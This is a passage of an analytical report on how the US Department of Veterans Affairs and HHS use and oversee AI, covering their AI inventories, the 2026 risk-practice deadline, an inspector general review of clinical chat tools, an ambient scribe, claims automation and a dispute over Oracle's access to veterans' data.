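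VA uses AI to fill in parts of the memos that benefits claims processors write about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. According to Oliverio's article in Military Times, VA reported that the tool was 98.12% accurate, had been used on more than 181,000 forms and had saved 54,581 hours. That is about 18 minutes per form. If the accuracy rate refers to whole forms, the tool would have made errors on about 3,400 of them, but the rate could also refer to individual answers. The article doesn't specify which, or how many mistakes staff caught.

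Auditors have criticized VA's inventories before. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended that VA, HHS and 13 other agencies supply all the required information and follow the reporting instructions. VA agreed, but GAO found its next list incomplete as well. In September 2025, Harris told Congress (*Veterans Affairs*) that VA still hadn't carried out the recommendation and that faulty data could undermine its oversight of AI. She testified before VA published its 2025 list, so her criticism doesn't apply directly to it. But Friedler told FedScoop that the new list had less detail than the 2024 one about how VA protected veterans.

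### Comparing the two departments

VA labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact. FedScoop reported that VA accounted for the majority of the government's high-impact uses, but 215 is 48% of the government's total of 445. The health and medical counts below come from Brookings.

| | HHS | VA |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in 2024 | 271 | 229 |
| Uses listed in 2025 | 447 | 367 |
| Health and medical uses, 2025 | 89 | 166 |
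| High-impact uses, 2025 | 2 | 215 |
| High-impact share, 2025 | 0.4% | 59% |

The departments' missions explain some of the difference. VA's AI often affects individual veterans' care or benefits, while a tool that helps NIH staff sort scientific papers is unlikely to affect anyone's rights or safety directly.

But VA's health care work can't explain all of its high-impact labels. Even if all 166 of its health and medical uses were high-impact, at least 49 of its 215 high-impact uses would have to come from other areas. High-impact uses outside health care include VA's public website chatbot and, according to GovExec, a call center voicebot and a security tool that detects unusual behavior. HHS has 89 health and medical uses but only two high-impact uses in total. VA evidently applies the label more broadly than HHS does, but Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite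 clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reported that VA did not apply it to its staff chat tools.

The comparison is therefore a good reason to question HHS's labels, but it can't show which department is right. HHS may be overlooking risky tools, or VA may be labelling some harmless ones as a precaution. A fairer test would have the same reviewers classify similar tools from both departments without knowing the original labels. The reviewers would need more information than the inventories provide, because many entries are only a sentence or two long.

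### The April 2026 deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3 deadline for the minimum risk practices.

VA said it had complied. Without announcing it, VA posted a new version of its inventory with answers in all nine risk management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. That could mean VA stopped using tools that weren't ready, as OMB intended, but the change in status alone doesn't prove that it did.

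Brookings published a much less favorable figure on April 15, reporting that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some required risk information. That is hard to reconcile with VA's update, because there were only 445 high-impact uses in total. If VA had completed its answers for 90 of them, at least 20% would have been complete. Brookings probably used data from before the update, or it counted some of VA's answers as incomplete. GAO officials told Military Times that the principle for overseeing AI should be "Show me, don't just tell me," but a completed answer is only VA's own account of its work.

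HHS did not reply to FedScoop or post an update. This may be less serious than it looks, because HHS had listed both of its high-impact uses as pre-deployment and so had no risk fields to complete. iVeri-Fi may be an exception. If the contractor was still using it for real decisions, HHS had to have the safeguards in place by April 3 unless the tool qualified for an exemption.

FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention waivers, and it reported none at HHS or VA. Its one example was a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for which the Energy Department had waived independent review. The department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

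Agencies had easier ways to avoid the requirements than requesting a waiver, which they would have to justify publicly. The Energy Department relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security, which also missed the deadline, updated its list in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had moved a license plate reader from deployment back to a pilot and deleted its risk information. The department had also downgraded a border identity tool without giving a reason. Tom Bowman of CDT complained that the decisions most in need of explanation were the ones the department explained least.

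Neither department appears to have published a 2026 inventory yet. In June 2026, the newest list on HHS's inventory page was the one from January. A government shutdown had delayed both departments' previous lists until late January, so the next ones may not appear until early 2027.

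## What watchdogs and congressional hearings found about care and benefits

In 2026, inspectors interviewed VA officials and read their internal messages, and members of Congress questioned officials and contractors in public. These inquiries could reveal what a department leaves out of its own strategies and inventories. They covered the chat tools that clinicians use, the software that prepares benefits claims and the company that supplies VA's new health records system.

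### Chat tools in the clinic

VA lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. A clinician pastes in a visit transcript or part of a medical record, adds a prompt, and gets back a draft that can go into the patient's record.

VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's independent watchdog, began reviewing this practice on October 14, 2025, but a government shutdown stopped the work for more than three weeks. On January 15, 2026, before finishing the review, the OIG published an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The chief AI officer and the acting head of VHA's National AI Institute, which had three employees, were collaborating informally to run AI for health care. Their teams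 had not coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when they gave clinicians the tools.

VA OIG published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on June 11. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VHA and VA's technology office until February 2. They also used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, with prompts they had peer-reviewed and tested, and checked the output against the originals. VA had no comparable process for the prompts its clinicians used.

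VA has no way to measure how many clinicians use the tools for patient care. The best evidence the OIG found was an app where staff share prompts. Of the 135 prompts there, 79 (59%) were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing information. Staff who share prompts are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, so this percentage can't be applied to all use of the tools, but it does show that clinical use was not rare among those staff.

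The inspectors did not compare AI-drafted notes with what happened in the visits, so they have no error rate for VA's tools. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination (made-up content) rate of 1.5%. The study classed 44% of those hallucinations as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody caught them. The AI also left out 3.5% of clinically relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. Serious errors of each kind therefore come to less than 1%. VA's rates could be higher or lower, since they depend on the model and the prompt.

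### Why the OIG rejected the search engine comparison

VA did not label either chat tool high-impact, so it did not apply the minimum risk practices to them. Its AI leaders told the inspectors that using the tools was like using a search engine, and stressed individual users' responsibility. The OIG called the analogy "flawed" because a search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool rewrites the material it receives into something new.

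A summary of a patient's record is harder for a clinician to check than a fact looked up online. A doctor who looks up a drug dose can see who published the page and compare it with another. But a summary of a long medical record can read fluently and still leave out a blood thinner, and the doctor would have to reread the record to find the omission. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web, but this doesn't help with errors in summarizing a patient's own record.

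VA made a better argument after the January memo, when an official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. That bears on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, but human oversight doesn't settle the question. VA labels its ambient scribe high-impact even though clinicians must approve its drafts too, and the department has not published a reason for treating similar drafts differently. It placed none of its AI uses in the inventory category for uses presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

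VA could label particular uses of VA GPT as high-impact, such as writing clinical notes. Labelling every use that way would be excessive, because much of what employees ask a chat tool to do is harmless.

### Records that don't show AI use

VA has no way to find the records that AI helped to write. If clinicians shared a prompt that tends to drop one type of medication from summaries, someone might notice the fault in one patient's record. But VA couldn't find the other notes written with that prompt, warn those patients' doctors or count how often the fault occurred.

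VHA's patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none, but the system had no AI category. A safety manager might record a wrong prescription as a medication error without knowing that a chat tool had drafted the note behind it. The patient safety center asked for an AI category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not formally decided whether to add one. The OIG could therefore document a failure of process, but neither it nor VA can tell how often the tools have harmed patients, or whether they have harmed any.

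The OIG traced the weak oversight partly to a deliberate choice. One VA AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The OIG accepted that this was consistent with M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI, but objected that the memo also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

### Three recommendations and a 2027 target

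The OIG made three recommendations to VA's under secretary for health:

1. review how VHA uses the chat tools, define which clinical uses it permits and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks
2. evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools such as the ambient scribe to clinical use of the chat tools
3. build AI risks into existing patient safety programs and train staff to report AI-related events

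VA agreed with the second and third and agreed "in principle" with the first. It promised guidance on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training, along with penalties for inappropriate use. It had already added a patient safety representative to a subcommittee that assesses AI.

VA's target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for the minimum practices. The second recommendation is only to evaluate whether safeguards should carry over, so VA could complete it without changing either tool's label. John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed the response in May, has quit, according to FedScoop's *VA Office of Inspector General* page, so someone else will have to do the work.

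### What FedScoop made of the report

FedScoop's June 12 story, *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, gets most of the watchdog report's substance right. It covers the search engine comparison, the lack of coordination with the patient safety center and the untraceable records. It also covers the link between the lax oversight and OMB's push to remove barriers, which is probably the watchdog report's most important finding for other agencies.

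The OIG found that VA's leaders had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. Clinicians used tools that VA had approved, distributed and taught them to use, and the inspectors had no measure of how quickly clinicians adopted them. FedScoop's headline is therefore wrong about who was in a hurry, though the article's first sentence places responsibility on the department.

The story also reported that VA "concurred with the recommendations", leaving out "in principle", which Nextgov/FCW included. FedScoop wrote that the OIG's second recommendation was for VA to "require safeguards", which follows the OIG's executive summary but is stronger than the recommendation itself. FedScoop omitted the 2027 target dates and the count of clinical prompts, so readers could not judge how slowly VA planned to act or how limited the evidence on usage was.

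### The ambient scribe

VA's ambient scribe only drafts visit notes, a narrower job than that of the chat tools. With the patient's spoken consent, it records the conversation, identifies who is speaking and turns what they said into a structured note for the clinician to edit and approve.

The OIG credited VA with applying all seven minimum practices to the scribe, and highlighted the feedback loop and the ability to detect patterns of error as protections the chat tools lacked. It relied on OMB's memo and an internal VA page of requirements, and reported no test results. Its comparison of the two kinds of tool is therefore better evidence of what VA requires than of how well the scribe performs.

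VA began choosing a vendor in 2023 with a competition called the AI Tech Sprint. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* reported that Abridge was one of two winners. In July 2024, VA announced that it intended to give pilot contracts to Abridge and Microsoft's Nuance without further competition. Knowtex, a finalist in the sprint, later replaced Nuance. Abridge's contract was reportedly worth $5.3 million.

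VA planned to pilot ambient listening at ten sites by the end of 2025. GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities* reports that Charles Worthington, then VA's AI chief, told Congress the department was running "structured pilots" to decide what to buy for all its hospitals, so that each would not buy its own version. The tool went live in October 2025. ClearanceJobs named Dallas, Kansas City and San Francisco among the first sites and reported plans to go nationwide in 2026.

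Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that by September 14, 2026, VA was planning a gradual expansion of the scribe and seeking an enterprise contract. Eight days later, Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that VA had selected Abridge to work with both VA's old and new record systems. The $775.7 million is the value of the whole contract, on which Abridge has one seat, so Abridge won't necessarily earn that much.

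Other outlets covered this history. FedScoop's June story mentions the scribe only briefly, as a contrast with the chat tools, and omits who makes the product, how VA chose it and what the pilots found.

The published results are limited. At a September 2025 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Tom Barrett, put the time saved at two or three hours a week per provider (transcript in House Veterans’ Affairs Committee, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). VA had not yet launched its pilot, so the figure must have come from another source.

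VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System's *Transforming care through conversation* (2026), a press release, has more figures:

- clinicians used a scribe in 55% of visits
- "documentation output" rose by 17%
- note-taking took an average of two minutes less per appointment

A clinician with 15 appointments a day would save two and a half hours a week at that rate, which fits Barrett's estimate. But it isn't clear whether the numbers describe VA's own pilot, because the press release introduces them with "their initial testing phase" right after a sentence about health care outside VA. The press release gives no sample size or comparison group, and no figure for its claim of better accuracy. A 17% rise in output may only mean longer notes.

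Patients seem to react favorably. A VA official said in *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025) that veterans felt more connected to a provider who wasn't typing. That is a benefit, but patients can't tell during the visit whether the note is right. VA tells them that the scribe "makes sure everything is captured accurately", but has offered no error rate to support this. The most useful figure would be the number of mistakes that remain in notes after clinicians sign them.

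### Tools that gather evidence and tools that would decide

VA's benefits staff use AI mostly to assemble evidence. U.S. Medicine described a smart search that finds information in veterans' claims folders. A larger tool, Automated Decision Support, retrieves records and checks them against the rules. For example, if a sailor's claim depends on service within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, the tool looks for the location and dates and shows the claims processor that "this piece has been satisfied".

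VA official Margarita Devlin told an April 2026 House hearing that the AI "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim," according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing, but Dems worry* (2026). That is accurate for the final decision, but marking a requirement as satisfied is a small judgment, and a processor under pressure may accept it without opening the evidence. Another official said the processor can look for a record if the tool fails to find it, but that safeguard works only when the processor suspects the record exists.

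Members also argued over accuracy. Devlin put it at more than 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that only 83.31% of whole claims were correct. These figures can both be correct. If a claim has three issues and staff decide each one correctly 94% of the time, independently of the others, the whole claim will be right about 83% of the time. Both figures combine claims that went through the tool with claims that did not, so they can't show whether automation helps or hurts accuracy. The War Horse reported that accuracy had been below VA's 98% target for more than a decade, so AI can't be the only cause of the shortfall.

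VA already automates some decisions on payments to survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. In April 2026 the OIG reported that almost all of the automated decisions and letters it reviewed had legal or procedural problems. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* put the number at 8,000 and reported that they omitted favorable findings and summarized the evidence incompletely. Those omissions could make it harder for survivors to appeal. Neither FedScoop nor GAO described this system as AI, and plain rule-based software can make the same mistakes. The system is still the closest available test of letting software produce VA's decisions.

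VA's strategy plans for software to make preliminary decisions on disability claims. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony given on July 13, GAO's chief scientist warned that even the designers of generative AI may not fully understand how it produces its output, which makes errors harder to detect and could complicate a veteran's appeal (Thomas, 2026). He drew on earlier GAO reports and had not tested VA's claims tools.

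In his testimony, he credited VA with finally carrying out GAO's recommendation on its AI inventory, along with 28 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made on disability compensation since 2021.

At the same hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that its automation and AI pilots "often produce incorrect information". VA's Robert Orifici answered that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That doesn't resolve her objection that too few employees remained to check the software properly. About 480,000 of the 600,000 pending claims were still waiting for evidence, so VA has a strong reason to want faster tools.

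Budzinski gave no error rate. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, attributed the complaint to some VA employees, while FedScoop's story is less clear about the source. Employees made similar complaints that November, when Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, reported that an automated tool's mistakes could lead to delayed or denied benefits. People who use a tool every day are good sources on the kinds of mistakes it makes, but they see too few claims to establish how common those mistakes are.

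### A chatbot for veterans

In August 2026, VA added a chatbot built on a large language model to its "Contact Us" page. Will (2026) reported in *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* that the chatbot was still in beta testing. It directs veterans to information about benefits and services but cannot connect them to a person. VA warns users that answers may be inaccurate, tells them not to use it for medical questions or emergencies, and discourages them from entering personal details.

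Those limits keep the risk fairly low, though a wrong answer about eligibility could still discourage someone from applying. The risk will rise if VA adds the personalized, signed-in version it planned for later in the year, because veterans may then take an answer as a statement about their own case. A VA product owner wrote that her team had created its own AI governance documents. FedScoop's story quotes her, VA's website and a spokesman, but includes no test results or outside assessment of the chatbot.

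### Oracle and veterans' data

Oracle supplies the electronic health record system that VA is installing in its hospitals. In August 2026 FedScoop reported that VA had raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to almost $27 billion. FedScoop also reported that Takano, the senior Democrat on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, cited the story in a letter to the chairman, and that members said at a September hearing that they had learned of the increase from the news.

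The committee unanimously subpoenaed Oracle co-chief executive Mike Sicilia and chairman Larry Ellison. Sicilia appeared on November 19 with executive vice president Seema Verma. *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies* (Oliverio, 2026) led with the contract, while *A ‘signal’ to government contractors* (Will, 2026) gave more prominence to an accusation that Oracle wanted veterans' health data to train AI.

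Budzinski said Oracle's sales team had been seeking commercial terms that "would virtually allow you to own this data." Takano said VA had told Congress about a "long and feisty" discussion with Oracle over the use of the data, but the executives said they did not know of one. "We have zero access to the data of the veterans," Verma said, adding that Oracle did not use it for any purpose.

Both statements could be true, because Verma was describing what Oracle can see and do now, while Budzinski was describing terms Oracle allegedly wanted for the future. At the September 2025 hearing, Barrett had said that the law already bars vendors from using veterans' data for other purposes. If he is right, a favorable contract alone would not allow Oracle to train its models on the data.

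FedScoop reported no document from either side that would settle the matter. The contract's data terms, VA's notes of the disputed discussion and logs of who has opened veterans' records would be better evidence than the testimony. The committee will have another chance to ask for them on December 10, when Ellison is due to appear, according to *Here’s how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026).
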